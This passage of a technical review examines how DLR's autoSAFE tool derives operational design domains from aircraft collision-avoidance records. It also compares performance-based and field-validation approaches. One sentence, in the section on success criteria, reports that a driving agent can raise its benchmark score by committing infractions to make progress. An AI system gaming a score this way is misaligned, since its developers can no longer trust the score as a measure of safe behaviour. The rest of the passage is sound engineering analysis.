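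The published scores therefore show that the software runs with twelve parameters. To show that it also finds the boundary, the DLR team would have to report the number of anchors and the false inclusions at a calibrated threshold, using separately drawn points inside and outside the boundary.

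## What changes when recorded data replace synthetic samples?

Recorded conditions rarely cover an ODD evenly, and large parts of it may have no records. Christensen and colleagues also tested autoSAFE on 622,110 records from VerticalCAS and 385,925 from HorizontalCAS, two aircraft collision avoidance systems. Nearly every condition the tool accepted was inside the known ODD, but the tool left out more than a third of the ODD, probably because no record came near that part.

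### The known ODD is a plain box

Both systems are research versions of ACAS X, which Katz (2025) lists among the collision avoidance systems that regulators have validated and accepted. According to Christensen and colleagues, the full system needs too much memory for current aircraft computers, so researchers have compressed its decision rules into neural networks.

For VerticalCAS, the known ODD covers relative altitudes up to 3,000 feet above or below, vertical rates up to 3,000 feet per minute for the system's own aircraft, and 0 to 40 seconds until closest approach. The previous advisory can be any of nine, and the other aircraft always flies level. HorizontalCAS has seven parameters: the distance and bearing to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Its ODD restricts the system's own aircraft to speeds between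 840 and 870 feet per second, a band only 18 knots wide.

Neither ODD contains any relations between parameters, so each is a plain box that a table of ranges describes perfectly. The synthetic regions, by contrast, had a missing corner, a hole, a gap or a bend, and the main reason to use autoSAFE is to find such features.

The limits of the box are also partly chosen. The January version of the paper set them at 1,500 metres and 26 metres per second, or about 4,900 feet and 5,100 feet per minute, making that box 2.8 times as large as the revised one. DLR's 2026 coverage study of VerticalCAS used a third set of limits. Recall depends directly on this choice. If all the records lie within the revised box, a region that covers 63% of that box would cover only about 23% of the January box.

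DLR also used the limits of the known ODD to rescale the parameters before building the region. A developer who doesn't know the ODD would need other limits, such as the lowest and highest recorded values, and could get a different region.

### The records come from simulation

The VerticalCAS records almost certainly come from simulated flights, although the January version calls VerticalCAS a real-world use case. The records are taken from two earlier DLR studies. Christensen, Anilkumar Girija and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the AI-Based Realization of ACAS X Towards Real-World Application*, built both systems for FlightGear, a flight simulator used in research, and fed their advisories to the simulated aircraft's autopilot. The published code for that study, DLR's *pyCASX*, also runs with FlightGear. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Model-Based System Engineering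 and DevOps*, ran one vertical and one horizontal scenario with several other aircraft, again in simulation.

"Real-world" then describes the application. The inputs and decision rules come from a system designed for actual aircraft, and the parameter ranges weren't invented to test autoSAFE. The records are still a more realistic test than rings and discs, because they follow from how aircraft move and how the system responds. But the study can't show how well autoSAFE works with the errors and human behaviour in a real flight log.

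An autopilot can follow every advisory from a collision avoidance system immediately, but a pilot may respond late or not at all. A late response leads to states that the simulated aircraft never reached, such as a small height difference seconds before the closest approach. Stroeve (2025), in *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems*, notes that validation studies of such systems have relied heavily on simulating large sets of encounters and given only limited attention to sensor errors and variation in pilot performance.

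Sensor errors would affect autoSAFE directly. Suppose the true altitude limit is 3,000 feet and the recorded altitudes have a typical error of 50 feet. Some records from just below the limit will read 3,050 or 3,100 feet. An anchor always has an affinity of 1, so the region will include these false readings whatever the threshold. In the synthetic tests, the calibrated halo shrank as anchors accumulated, but with noisy records it can't shrink below the size of the errors, and a larger log will contain a few more extreme errors.

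### High precision and low recall

DLR used a million test points for each system. The precision, recall and IoU in the table are for a membership threshold of 10⁻¹⁶, the lowest the team evaluated. The HorizontalCAS IoU is calculated from its precision and recall, and the last row is calculated from the share of test points inside the known ODD.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used | 4 | 7 |
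| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Recall | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| IoU | 0.633 | 0.653 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.9999 | 0.558 | 0.406 |
| IoU from accepting every test point | 0.789 | 0.738 |

autoSAFE had a lower IoU than a method that accepts everything, mostly because of a flaw in the test. The known ODD contains more than 70% of the test points, compared with 18.9% for the cut square, so accepting everything still scores well. The records also don't fill the ODD, so a method that follows them closely loses recall.

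High precision is easy to achieve here too. If every record lies inside the box, a region drawn tightly around any of them will have a precision near 1, even if it covers only a tiny part of the ODD. Precision falls only when the region extends outside the box. If autoSAFE included a large gap between records inside the box, the test would count the conditions in that gap as correct. The study therefore can't measure the false inclusions that matter most for a region with holes.

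According to the revised paper, recall is low because a third of the ODD is far from any record, not because the kernels were too narrow to bridge the gaps between records. The results support this explanation. At a threshold of 10⁻¹⁶, a single anchor includes any condition within 8.6 kernel widths, so the excluded conditions must be farther than that from every anchor.

The DLR team also rebuilt the VerticalCAS region from two random sets of 5,000 anchors each. Recall was 0.633 and 0.634, almost exactly the same as with all 622,110 anchors. This is evidence against the January version's explanation, which attributed the low recall to a low density of anchors. The missing third of the region probably consists of a few large blocks, such as combinations of altitude and vertical rate that the simulated encounters never produced. If it consisted of small gaps between records, the wider kernels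 of the smaller sets should have filled some of them and raised recall.

Some of the missing combinations may be impossible. For instance, an aircraft whose previous advisory was to climb may never be descending at full speed a moment later. AutoSAFE would be right to leave such a combination out, but the test counts it as a false exclusion because the known ODD has no relations between parameters. Other combinations may be possible but missing because nobody simulated them. An expert has to review the missing combinations, because neither the records nor the known ODD shows which ones are impossible.

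HorizontalCAS is more sensitive to the threshold than VerticalCAS. Raising the threshold from 10⁻¹⁶ to 0.9999 removed 38% of the accepted part of the HorizontalCAS ODD, compared with 12% for VerticalCAS. This is consistent with HorizontalCAS having sparser records. If spread evenly over the box, the VerticalCAS records would provide about 41 values along each continuous parameter for every previous advisory, while the HorizontalCAS records would provide only six or seven. Much more of the HorizontalCAS region therefore depends on weak support from distant anchors.

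### Why a 10% budget allows a recall of 0.592

With a false-exclusion budget of 10%, the calibrated VerticalCAS region had a recall of 0.592, so it left out 41% of the known ODD. The region can still meet the budget because the budget and recall weight conditions differently. The budget applies to records, so conditions that occur more often count more. Recall here depends mostly on volume, so a rare combination of conditions counts about as much as a common one.

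Suppose that 95% of a system's records come from one fifth of its ODD. A region that covers only that fifth would reject 5% of the records, a false-exclusion rate well within a 10% budget, but its recall would be 0.2. In the synthetic calibration tests, a false-exclusion rate of 10% meant a recall of 0.9 because the DLR team drew the records evenly from the known region.

The budget is more useful for everyday operation because it predicts how often the system will stop unnecessarily. Recall is more useful for checking whether the data cover the designers' intended ODD. A developer who reports only the budget could hide that two-fifths of the intended ODD has no support.

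The budget also depends on where the records came from. DLR's earlier studies chose scenarios to demonstrate collision avoidance rather than to match the mix of encounters in real traffic. If future encounters inside the ODD were distributed like the test points, the calibrated region would reject 41% of them.

### Agreement between fitted regions

The DLR team also compared autoSAFE's regions with seven others that it fitted to the same records. The table gives the IoU of each with autoSAFE's. The last row, calculated from the precision and recall above, is the IoU between autoSAFE's region and the full set of test points.

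| Region compared with autoSAFE's | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN core support | 0.786 | 0.573 |
| Nearest-neighbour support | 0.737 | 0.539 |
| k-means boundaries | 0.684 | 0.762 |
| Hulls around clusters | 0.534 | 0.657 |
| Single rounded envelope | 0.522 | 0.550 |
| Kernel density estimation by cluster | 0.250 | 0.184 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.250 | 0.174 |
| Every test point | 0.50 | 0.49 |

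DBSCAN forms clusters around records with enough close neighbours, and k-means assigns each record to the nearest of several centres. The single envelope replaces the convex hull and depends only on the anchors' average position and the greatest distance of any anchor from that position.

These IoU values measure agreement between methods, not accuracy. In the synthetic tests, one of the two regions was the truth, so a low IoU meant that the method was wrong. With recorded data, both regions are estimates from the same records. Two methods that wrongly fill the same empty block still agree there. If one method finds a real hole and the other fills it, their IoU falls, but we can't tell from the score which method was right.

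IoU values such as 0.522 and 0.534 also provide little evidence that two methods found the same shape, because a region containing every test point would have an IoU of about 0.5 with autoSAFE's region.

Kernel density estimation differs most from autoSAFE. Their regions have an IoU of 0.250 for VerticalCAS, and the overlap's share of the test points can't exceed the IoU. The overlap therefore contains at most 25% of the points, while autoSAFE accepts about 50%. The density region must leave out at least half of autoSAFE's region, possibly because it drops rare conditions. The IoU doesn't show which region is better. AutoSAFE's region is better if designers want the system to handle those conditions, but the density region may be better if the rare records come from faulty sensors.

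Low agreement between methods can still help an engineer decide which conditions to examine. Those that some methods accept and others reject are good candidates for expert review or further simulation, especially if the methods disagree over a whole block of conditions.

### Records along a track

The synthetic benchmark draws each anchor independently and evenly, and the convergence theorem assumes the same. A simulator or flight recorder instead captures successive moments of the same encounter. One second later, the time to closest approach has fallen by about a second and the altitude has changed by a few feet. The records therefore form tracks through the parameter space, with short gaps along each track and possibly much longer gaps between tracks.

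AutoSAFE sets its kernel widths from the median distance between nearest neighbours, which in recorded data depends mostly on the logging rate. For example, 100 encounters of 100 seconds each, recorded once per second, give 10,000 anchors, and the widest kernels span about three seconds of travel. With ten records per second, they span only a third of a second. The kernels become nine times narrower, although the log contains the same encounters. Merging duplicates helps only if the recording resolution is coarser than the steps between records.

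If the kernels are narrow, the region can exclude valid conditions that lie between tracks. Randomly chosen calibration records may not reveal this, because they come from the same tracks as the anchors. The VerticalCAS tracks were apparently dense enough to avoid the problem, since a random set of 5,000 anchors, which breaks up most tracks, gave the same recall. A developer with only a few long flights could still encounter it. One check is to thin the log, rebuild the region and see whether it grows.

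### Copies

A log with rounded values contains many duplicate points, which independent draws from a continuous region never produce. Before they were merged, the duplicates in the DLR test described earlier lowered the overlap with the duplicate-free region to 0.685 with calibrated kernel widths, but only to 0.820 with fixed widths. Calibration therefore made autoSAFE more sensitive to duplicates, because it ties all the kernel widths to the median gap.

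A few duplicate records do little harm. On the ring, duplicating 10% of the anchors once gave an overlap of 0.971. The duplicates and their originals then make up 18% of the log, and each has a neighbour at distance zero. For evenly spread anchors in two dimensions, these zero distances lower the median gap by about 16%.

The median gap drops abruptly once a third of the anchors have one copy each, because half of all the records then have a neighbour at distance zero. A long cruise could easily produce that many copies, so merging them is essential for the calibrated version.

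### Angles, categories and constants

All the synthetic parameters were ordinary numbers on a continuous scale. The aviation data contain three kinds of parameter that don't fit this description.

Bearing and relative heading wrap round at 180°. Headings of 179° and −179° differ by 2°, but autoSAFE's kernels compute the difference as 358°. Anchors on one side of this seam therefore give almost no support to conditions just across it. For relative heading, the seam falls where the other aircraft is flying in the opposite direction, as in a head-on encounter. DLR's test points and known ODD wrap correctly, so any valid conditions lost at the seam lower the measured recall. The paper doesn't report how many were lost.

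One solution is to compute the difference between two angles a and b as

min(|a − b|, 360° − |a − b|).

The developer could also replace each angle with its sine and cosine, but this would increase the number of HorizontalCAS parameters from seven to nine and make the anchors sparser.

The code for the previous advisory is a category label, but AutoSAFE treats it as a number, so advisory 3 is nearer to advisory 4 than to advisory 8. Assuming that the tool rescales these codes like the other parameters, one step in the VerticalCAS code counts as much as 750 feet of altitude or 5 seconds of warning. In HorizontalCAS, one step counts as much as 12,500 feet of distance, 90° of bearing or 7.5 feet per second of the aircraft's own speed. These equivalences follow from the width of each range and the number of advisories, not from safety considerations.

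Christensen and colleagues defend treating VerticalCAS advisory codes as numbers on the grounds that neighbouring codes stand for similar commands. Whether they do depends on the order of the list. Stanford's original VerticalCAS, which DLR adapted, alternates between the two directions, with "descend" immediately before "climb". If DLR kept that numbering, records that follow an advisory to descend would support conditions that follow an advisory to climb. A separate region for each advisory would avoid this, but would split the VerticalCAS records into nine smaller sets. The developer could instead set the distance between each pair of advisories by hand.

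In the VerticalCAS records, the other aircraft's vertical rate is always zero. The DLR team dropped this parameter because it can't help distinguish one record from another, so the VerticalCAS test uses four parameters instead of five. This is reasonable for building the region but creates a serious gap in monitoring. A monitor that reads only the remaining four parameters would accept an encounter in which the other aircraft is descending at 3,000 feet per minute, although the data contain no such encounter. The developer should therefore turn each constant parameter into an explicit condition, in this case that the other aircraft is flying level within some tolerance.

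This resembles the take-off component that failed in warm air, but a parameter that nobody recorded is harder to notice than one that never varied, which is easy to find because its lowest and highest recorded values are equal.

### Shifts and wrong labels

Christensen and colleagues state that their tests don't establish stability when the distribution of conditions changes or the labels contain errors. Both are likely in a log that covers years of operation.

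Even if every future condition has occurred before, a change in how often each one occurs can make the false-exclusion rate exceed its budget. Suppose that 10% of the recorded encounters give less than ten seconds' warning, and that the region rejects 55% of these but only 5% of the others. The overall false-exclusion rate is 10%, as intended. If traffic changes so that half of all encounters give so little warning, the rate rises to 30%, although the region and the ODD have not changed.

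A developer can look for such changes by comparing recent data with the original records. SafeML, a research tool for monitoring classifiers, does this by measuring the difference between the cumulative distributions of trusted and incoming data. Its developers describe it as experimental, and users have to validate the alarm thresholds and the amount of data to compare. Checking one parameter at a time would miss a change in how two parameters are related if each one's distribution stayed the same.

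The effect of a label error on autoSAFE depends on the error's direction. If an invalid condition is logged as valid, it becomes an anchor, and no threshold can exclude it. A single isolated error does limited damage because autoSAFE gives it a narrow kernel. With 1,000 anchors, a threshold of 0.5 and a nearest neighbour three median gaps away along every parameter, the region wrongly accepted around the error has a radius of about 0.7 median gaps. A whole flight with a faulty sensor does more damage because its records lie close together, so they get wide kernels and reinforce one another. autoSAFE then treats the faulty flight as well-established operation.

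If a valid condition enters the log as an exclusion sample, the algorithm has to lower its affinity to the ceiling. This does the most damage deep inside the region, where many anchors support the condition. Suppose 20 anchors each give it a local affinity of 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.1. Shrinking only one kernel isn't enough, because the other 19 still give a combined affinity of nearly 1. The algorithm has to shrink all 20, which lowers the affinity around each anchor in every direction. One wrong label could therefore remove valid conditions some distance away.

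The DLR team's tests with exclusion samples used correct labels. The team could repeat them with 1% of the labels switched, without collecting new data. Because the known region determines the correct label for every point, they could measure exactly how much the errors changed the boundary.

### Do rankings on synthetic regions carry over?

The DLR aviation study can't show whether the method that performs best on synthetic data is also the best for a real log. Its IoU values between fitted regions measure only agreement, and ranking the methods by their IoU with the known box would be misleading, because a method that filled the empty blocks would score higher than one that followed the records closely. The convex hull, which did badly on the two discs and the curved band, might rank near the top.

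The methods rank so differently from one synthetic region to another that no single ranking could carry over to recorded data. Kernel density estimation was among the best methods on all four two-parameter regions but came fifth of seven on the five-parameter one. The support vector machine was nearly perfect on the two discs and almost useless on the curved band. To use these results to choose a method, a developer would first have to know which synthetic region most resembles the recorded data.

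Research on outlier detection offers similar but less direct evidence. Steinbuss and Böhm examined whether methods for generating artificial outliers that work well on one data set also work well on others, and concluded that their quality varies widely, partly with the data set. They also compared two uses of artificial outliers, training an ordinary classifier and tuning a one-class method, and found neither clearly better at detecting outliers. Their study ranks ways of making test data rather than ways of drawing a boundary, so it doesn't settle the question for ODDs.

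Image recognition is a looser comparison. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review how detectors trained on artificial images often perform worse on real ones. AutoSAFE doesn't face this exact problem, because a developer would build the final region from real records and use artificial ones only for testing. The review also describes a more modest use of synthetic data, in controlled experiments that reveal how a model fails. This use fits the ODD benchmark better. The growing halo was such a failure, and DLR could find and correct it because it knew the true boundary.

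The same approach would work for most of the problems in this section. Starting from the ring or the cut square, a developer could place the anchors along tracks, round their values, add duplicates and sensor errors, and turn one parameter into an angle or a category. By making these changes one at a time, the developer could see which ones alter the methods' ranking. If none do, the developer has some reason to expect the ranking to hold for a recorded log with the same features.

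Simulated systems also allow a more direct test. DLR could run thousands of new encounters in FlightGear, hold out whole encounters, and set the same false-exclusion limit for every method. The held-out encounters would show how often each method rejects valid conditions, and the number of test points in each region would show how tightly it fits. If the method with the smallest region at the same false-exclusion rate also performed best on the synthetic regions, that would be the first direct evidence that the synthetic ranking carries over.

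## Does recovering the region of the data show where the system is safe?

Recovering the region of the data doesn't show where the system is safe, because the region shows which conditions occurred but not how the system performed in them. Suppose a system's recorded conditions fill the cut square evenly, and the system fails in every condition within 2 units of (−2, 2). That disc has an area of 12.6, about a sixth of the region. A perfect reconstruction has an IoU of 1 with the region of the data, but only 0.83 with the region where the system works. More records don't help, because the anchors fill the disc as densely as everything around it. By DLR's convergence theorem, autoSAFE therefore eventually accepts almost every condition in the disc.

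A data-derived ODD can also leave out safe conditions that nobody recorded. AutoSAFE left out more than a third of the known VerticalCAS ODD, and the records don't show whether the system would have failed there.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their region reflects where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe. They treat showing that the system is safe within that region as a separate task. They describe the derived ODD as one "reproducible evidence artifact" in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

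This is a reasonable answer, but the paper goes further elsewhere, calling affinity "a measure of proximity to known safe conditions" and suggesting its use to warn operators before they cross the safety boundary. That works only if someone has already shown that the anchors are safe.

### When a log is evidence of safety

Records can support a safety claim if they include outcomes. If a system has met a condition n times, independently and without failing, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten encounters without a failure give a bound of 26%, and it takes about 3,000 to get below 0.1%. Affinity doesn't reflect this difference, because autoSAFE merges repeated records. A developer could use the stored number of merged records as separate evidence, if the records come from different encounters.

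Gaps in a log are harder to interpret, because an empty block may mark a hazard that operators avoid, an impossible combination of conditions, or a route nobody has flown yet.

Records can also be dense in hazardous regions. For one experiment, the DLR team selected a block of the VerticalCAS data in which the two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The block makes up 2% of the known ODD's volume but contains 62,192 of the 622,110 records, or 10%. Records are therefore about five times as dense there as in the ODD as a whole, presumably because the simulated scenarios deliberately brought aircraft close together. The block would be one of the best-supported parts of the ODD if judged by density alone.

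### What exclusion samples add

The DLR researchers used this block to test exclusion samples. They chose 20,000 anchors at random from the records outside the block and gave the tool all 62,192 records inside it as exclusion samples, with an affinity ceiling of 0.01. The tool took 4,389 steps and narrowed 235 kernels. The table shows how many held-out test points in the block each method wrongly accepted.

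| Method | False inclusion in the block |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| AutoSAFE without exclusion samples | 4.2% |
| AutoSAFE with exclusion samples | 0.55% |

Most of the improvement over the hull comes from following the anchors closely, before the exclusion samples have any effect. But the 4.2% rate depends on labels, which the researchers used to remove the block's records from the anchors. In an unlabelled log, those records would have been eligible as anchors, and autoSAFE would have accepted the conditions around them.

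The researchers also defined the block with two simple inequalities. A developer who knows such a rule can apply it and get no false inclusions in the block. Exclusion samples are more useful when the developer has individual failures, for instance from incident reports, but no rule that explains them. But a handful of incidents would cover a hazard far less thoroughly than 62,192 samples.

All 72 synthetic tests of exclusion samples met the ceiling. The paper's proof guarantees this result, so the side effects are more informative. In the October revision, precision rose by up to 0.090 and recall fell by at most 0.047. The tool rejected up to 5.0% of the valid test points it had previously accepted, compared with 2.2% in the September revision. The October kernels are narrower and overlap less, so when one shrinks, its neighbours probably cover less of the gap.

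Unlabelled hazards remain in the region because the tool narrows only kernels that contribute at a labelled sample. In the VerticalCAS test, it left about 98.8% of the kernels unchanged, so a hazard supported only by those kernels stays in the region to the same degree as before.

Even close to a labelled sample, the protection is limited. Take a single anchor with a round kernel and an exclusion sample at a distance D from it. To bring the affinity at the sample down to 0.01, the tool has to reduce the kernel's variance v until

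exp(−D² / 2v) = 0.01,

which gives v ≈ D² / 9.2. With a membership threshold of 0.5, the anchor still supports every condition within √(2v ln 2) ≈ 0.39D. If the hazard extends closer to the anchor than that, part of it stays inside the region. A higher threshold would shrink the accepted area, but would also remove valid conditions around every other anchor.

### Drawing the boundary from performance

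A developer can instead run the system under many conditions, record whether it met its requirements, and draw the boundary between successes and failures.

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, studied when a simulated car collides as it approaches the slow tail of a traffic jam on a bend. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam from 5 to 20 km/h, and the angle covered by the car's radar from 10 to 25 degrees. They labelled each run as a collision or no collision, then used a Gaussian process classifier to estimate the probability of a collision in untested conditions from the most similar runs.

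The result depended on which runs the classifier received. Two sets of 100 runs, drawn by different sampling methods, gave boundaries up to 4.5 units apart (a unit is 1 km/h or 1 degree). With 1,000 runs each, the largest difference fell to 1.25 units. The classifier was least certain near the limits of the tested ranges. Each of the smaller sets had ten held-out runs, and the classifier misclassified none in one set and one in the other, but ten runs are too few to measure its accuracy.

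In the study, the margin between a collision and a safe outcome can be narrow. A car travelling at 47.3 km/h with a radar angle of 11.4 degrees hit a vehicle moving at 15.8 km/h. At almost the same speeds, a car with a radar angle of 13.3 degrees avoided the collision. The radar angle is a property of the car, so a developer writing an ODD would hold it constant and search only over the speeds.

A synthetic test of this approach needs a formula for the outcome. Suppose that a car detects a slower vehicle at a distance r and immediately brakes at a constant rate a. If the difference in speed is Δv, the car avoids a collision when

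Δv² ≤ 2ar.

With braking of 6 m/s² and detection at 12 metres, the known region contains every speed difference up to 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. The developer gives the method a sample of conditions, each labelled as a success or a failure, and compares the boundary it finds with the one given by the formula. Unlike the anchors in DLR's benchmark, the sample must include failures. Batsch and colleagues had no such formula and treated the simulation as the truth, though they note that physical tests would have to confirm it.

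The reference set can also come from a more thorough calculation instead of a formula. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses IoU to compare a learned set of safe states for a vehicle on a track with a reference set. With 30,000 samples spread uniformly, the learned set was too optimistic. Concentrating the samples on trajectories along the boundary gave a higher IoU. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026), on a related problem in control theory, found that sampling near the boundary took about as many samples as random sampling but tended to produce fewer errors of both kinds. Choosing informative conditions in this way requires running the system, so a developer who has only a log is limited to the conditions it contains.

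### Who decides what counts as success?

Some requirements have no clear pass or fail. In software testing, an oracle is whatever judges whether a program behaved correctly. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2024), in *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, use fuzzy oracles, which rate how acceptable the behaviour is. For example, if a lane change should leave a two-second gap, a fuzzy oracle could rate a gap of 1.9 seconds as nearly satisfactory and one of half a second as unacceptable. The paper's method looks for the conditions in which a driving feature meets its requirements and helps engineers turn those conditions into readable ODD statements, which they can update after deployment.

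In a case study of a lane-change assistant, the method improved scalability by 55%, allowing the feature to operate in a broader ODD. This figure measures a benefit of the new boundary, not its accuracy. To test accuracy on synthetic data, a developer would write a formula for how well the system meets each requirement under each condition. The known region would contain the conditions where every score reaches a chosen level, and the developer would give the method graded scores from sample runs as labels.

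The choice of requirement can move the boundary considerably. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated car must drive between two parked cars, and the gap narrows with each run. Below a certain width, a driving agent called TFv6 stops instead of driving through. Stopping avoids a collision but leaves the route unfinished, and an agent can get a higher driving score by committing infractions to make progress. The narrow gaps where the agent stops are inside the region if the label means "no collision" and outside it if the label means "completed the route".

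### Does dense data predict good performance?

Chemists and materials scientists use a similar concept, the applicability domain, which is the set of inputs for which a model's predictions are reliable. They have directly tested whether errors are smaller where data are denser.

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, estimated the density of the training data with kernels and gave each new input x a dissimilarity score:

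d(x) = 1 − density(x) / highest density at any training point.

The score d is close to 0 where training data are densest and 1 where there are none nearby. The researchers classified inputs with a low score as inside the domain. They point out that a model's domain has no unique ground truth, so they checked their classification against four definitions of the domain. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at the best cutoff for d.

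| Definition | A test input is inside if | Labels needed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | An expert considers the material similar to the training materials | The expert's grouping | 0.71–1.00 |
| Single error | The model's error is smaller than the typical error from always predicting the mean | The true value for each input | 0.65–0.95 |
| Grouped error | The same holds on average for inputs with similar scores | True values for many inputs | 0.76–1.00 |
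| Uncertainty | The model's error estimates are more accurate for its group than a simple baseline | True values and the model's own error estimates | 0–1.00 |

The grouped errors are the best evidence for relying on density. In 16 of 20 combinations of data set and model, the score separated good groups from bad ones perfectly. However, the researchers sorted the inputs into only about ten groups, using d itself, and chose the cutoff on those same groups. They acknowledge that this can lead to overfitting. A further problem for an ODD is that a group with a small average error can still contain a few severe failures.

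Single errors were harder to predict. The scores always ranked inputs better than chance, but in 7 of the 20 combinations the best cutoff accepted almost every input. For example, one model of superconductors had small errors on 62% of the test inputs. Accepting every test input gives an F1 of 0.77, the same as the reported score. The uncertainty results were the most mixed. Separation was perfect in nine combinations, but the ranking was worse than chance in two.

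One of the five data sets was synthetic, and F1 on single errors was higher there (0.89 to 0.95) than on the steel-strength and superconductor data (0.65 to 0.78). The synthetic inputs formed well-separated clusters, which probably made the outside points easier to recognise. When the researchers generated similar data without distinct clusters, their procedure no longer produced useful examples of inside and outside points.

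They also deliberately made the model fail by shuffling the true values in the synthetic data, so it had nothing to learn. The inputs and their density stayed the same, but every group of predictions was now outside the domain. A boundary based only on density would have been the same for the working model and the failed one.

The chemistry definition is closest to DLR's synthetic benchmark. Its known region would be a formula for which inputs count as similar, with no information about performance needed. For the other three definitions, the developer would choose a formula for the true values, train a model on part of the input space, and mark the inputs or groups where the model meets the chosen limit. The known region would depend on both the model and the limit. With one model of the synthetic data, Schultz and colleagues got a precision of 0.93 at their usual error limit. When they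 made the limit 100 times stricter, precision fell to 0.19, because few predictions met it and density couldn't distinguish them from the rest.

Performance is also linked more directly to the density of training data than to the density of operating records. A model usually learns best where it has many training examples, but an operating log may contain none of those examples. The VerticalCAS networks, for instance, learned compressed decision rules rather than the flight records that autoSAFE used.

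A model's own uncertainty is sometimes a better guide than distance from the data. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, measured what share of test points each method could accept before the average error exceeded a set limit. The best method trained several copies of a model on different samples of the data and used the spread of their predictions. It accepted 62% of the test points on average, while the best distance-based methods accepted 46% to 48%. Other uncertainty measures, including one based on random forests that accepted 30%, did worse than these distance-based methods. A Bayesian neural network accepted 45% when it assessed other models' predictions and 68% when it assessed its own. This suggests that a domain is specific to one model and may not carry over to another trained for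 the same task.

### The domain of a learned component

Ryan and McDermid made a related argument in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, presented at the computer safety conference SAFECOMP in 2024. People describe an operating domain in terms such as road layout, weather and traffic, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and can fail for reasons that no such description mentions. As an example, they show a photograph of street art on a building that an image recognition system identified as a bus. They also warn engineers not to assume that conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog or rain, are equally difficult for the network.

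This position paper argues that relying too heavily on the human description creates false confidence. It proposes examining the trained component to find its actual domain, then looking for safeguards against the gaps. It recommends retraining the component only if a gap is serious and nothing else deals with it more effectively. The paper includes no experiments, and its authors say they are unsure how feasible the approach is.

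A data-derived ODD doesn't avoid this problem, because people choose which parameters to log. If the failures depend on a pattern in the camera image, no boundary in speed and rainfall can separate them from the successes. Performance tests can at least reveal that a parameter is missing, if the system both passes and fails under what looks like the same condition. A synthetic test could include this difficulty by making the outcome depend on a variable that the method doesn't receive. The test would define the known region over the component's full input and label each input by whether the component handled it correctly.

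A developer also cannot infer the domain directly from the network's internal representation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that methods based on this representation detect whether an input produces unusual features inside the model, not whether the input itself is unusual. If the network represents street art and buses in the same way, these methods cannot distinguish the street art from an ordinary bus.

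### Costs and blind spots

The main advantage of a data-derived ODD is that it requires no data on outcomes. Developers often have the log already, and they don't have to make the system fail. Because the region depends only on the conditions, it stays the same when developers retrain the component. They can also compute it before the component exists, when they need an ODD to decide which training data to collect.

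Finding a performance boundary requires a working system and at least one run for every label. Developers can't safely cause collisions with real aircraft, so most failures have to come from simulation, and any error in the simulator moves the boundary. Retraining the system can also move it, so developers must then repeat at least some of the runs.

Rare failures are a more serious problem. A system that fails once in 1,000 encounters under some condition will pass a single test there 99.9% of the time, and the developer will then label the condition safe. Ruling out that failure rate would take about 3,000 clean runs per condition, or 3 million runs for 1,000 conditions. A classifier can reduce this number by combining results from neighbouring conditions, but only by assuming the failure rate changes smoothly between them.

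Performance alone doesn't define an ODD either, because designers may have good reasons to exclude conditions that the system handles well. Both approaches also work less well when there are many parameters, because neither records nor test runs can cover a large parameter space.

The two approaches work better together. A developer could use the data-derived region to decide where to test first, then run the system there and give autoSAFE the failures as exclusion samples. Conditions where the system passes but the data has no records would be candidates for extending the ODD, if the designers want the system to operate there.

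A synthetic benchmark could test this combination with two formulas, one for where the records come from and one for where the system works. In the cut square with the failing disc, about 166 of 1,000 evenly spread records would be failures. The developer could label all of them, then only 50, then only 5, each time leaving the unlabeled failures among the anchors and measuring how much of the disc each method still accepts.

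## How does field validation differ, and what does it add?

In field validation, developers observe whether the system works in whatever conditions occur during real operation. They may find failures inside the ODD or parameters that nobody listed, neither of which DLR's synthetic benchmark and aviation study could reveal. But they no longer have a known boundary to compare the ODD against, so they can't count every false inclusion and false exclusion.

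### From recorded data to operation

Developers can go from a log to full operation in stages, giving the system more influence at each one.

Field validation starts with replay, which means running the system and its monitor on recorded journeys in their original order. Replay shows how long each alarm would have lasted, which a false-exclusion rate doesn't. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of valid records, and a one-hour flight has one record per second. The 36 rejected records could form one 36-second alarm or 36 separate one-second alarms. A pilot might cope well with the one long alarm but soon learn to ignore the short ones.

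In silent running, the system computes its outputs on a live vehicle, but nobody uses them. Developers can find delays, sensor faults and missing signals that a cleaned log hides. However, the vehicle doesn't respond to the system, which can distort the inputs the monitor receives. VerticalCAS, for example, takes its own previous advisory as an input. If it silently advises a climb, the pilot doesn't hear the advice and the aircraft stays level. The monitor receives a combination of advisory and vertical rate that would be much rarer in normal use.

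In limited operation, the system's outputs take effect, but only on a few routes or in part of the ODD, and a monitor triggers a fallback when conditions leave the permitted region. Developers can widen this region as evidence accumulates. They should keep computing the system's outputs after a fallback, without acting on them. Otherwise they can't tell whether the system would have failed, and they won't get the evidence needed to correct a boundary that is too strict.

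Surveillance then continues for as long as the system is in service, because traffic, sensors and software all change.

In the second issue of its AI concept paper, EASA explicitly asks organisations introducing an AI-based system for aviation training to start gradually, with an overlap period in which to validate the system's performance.

### DLR's flight tests of an ODD monitor

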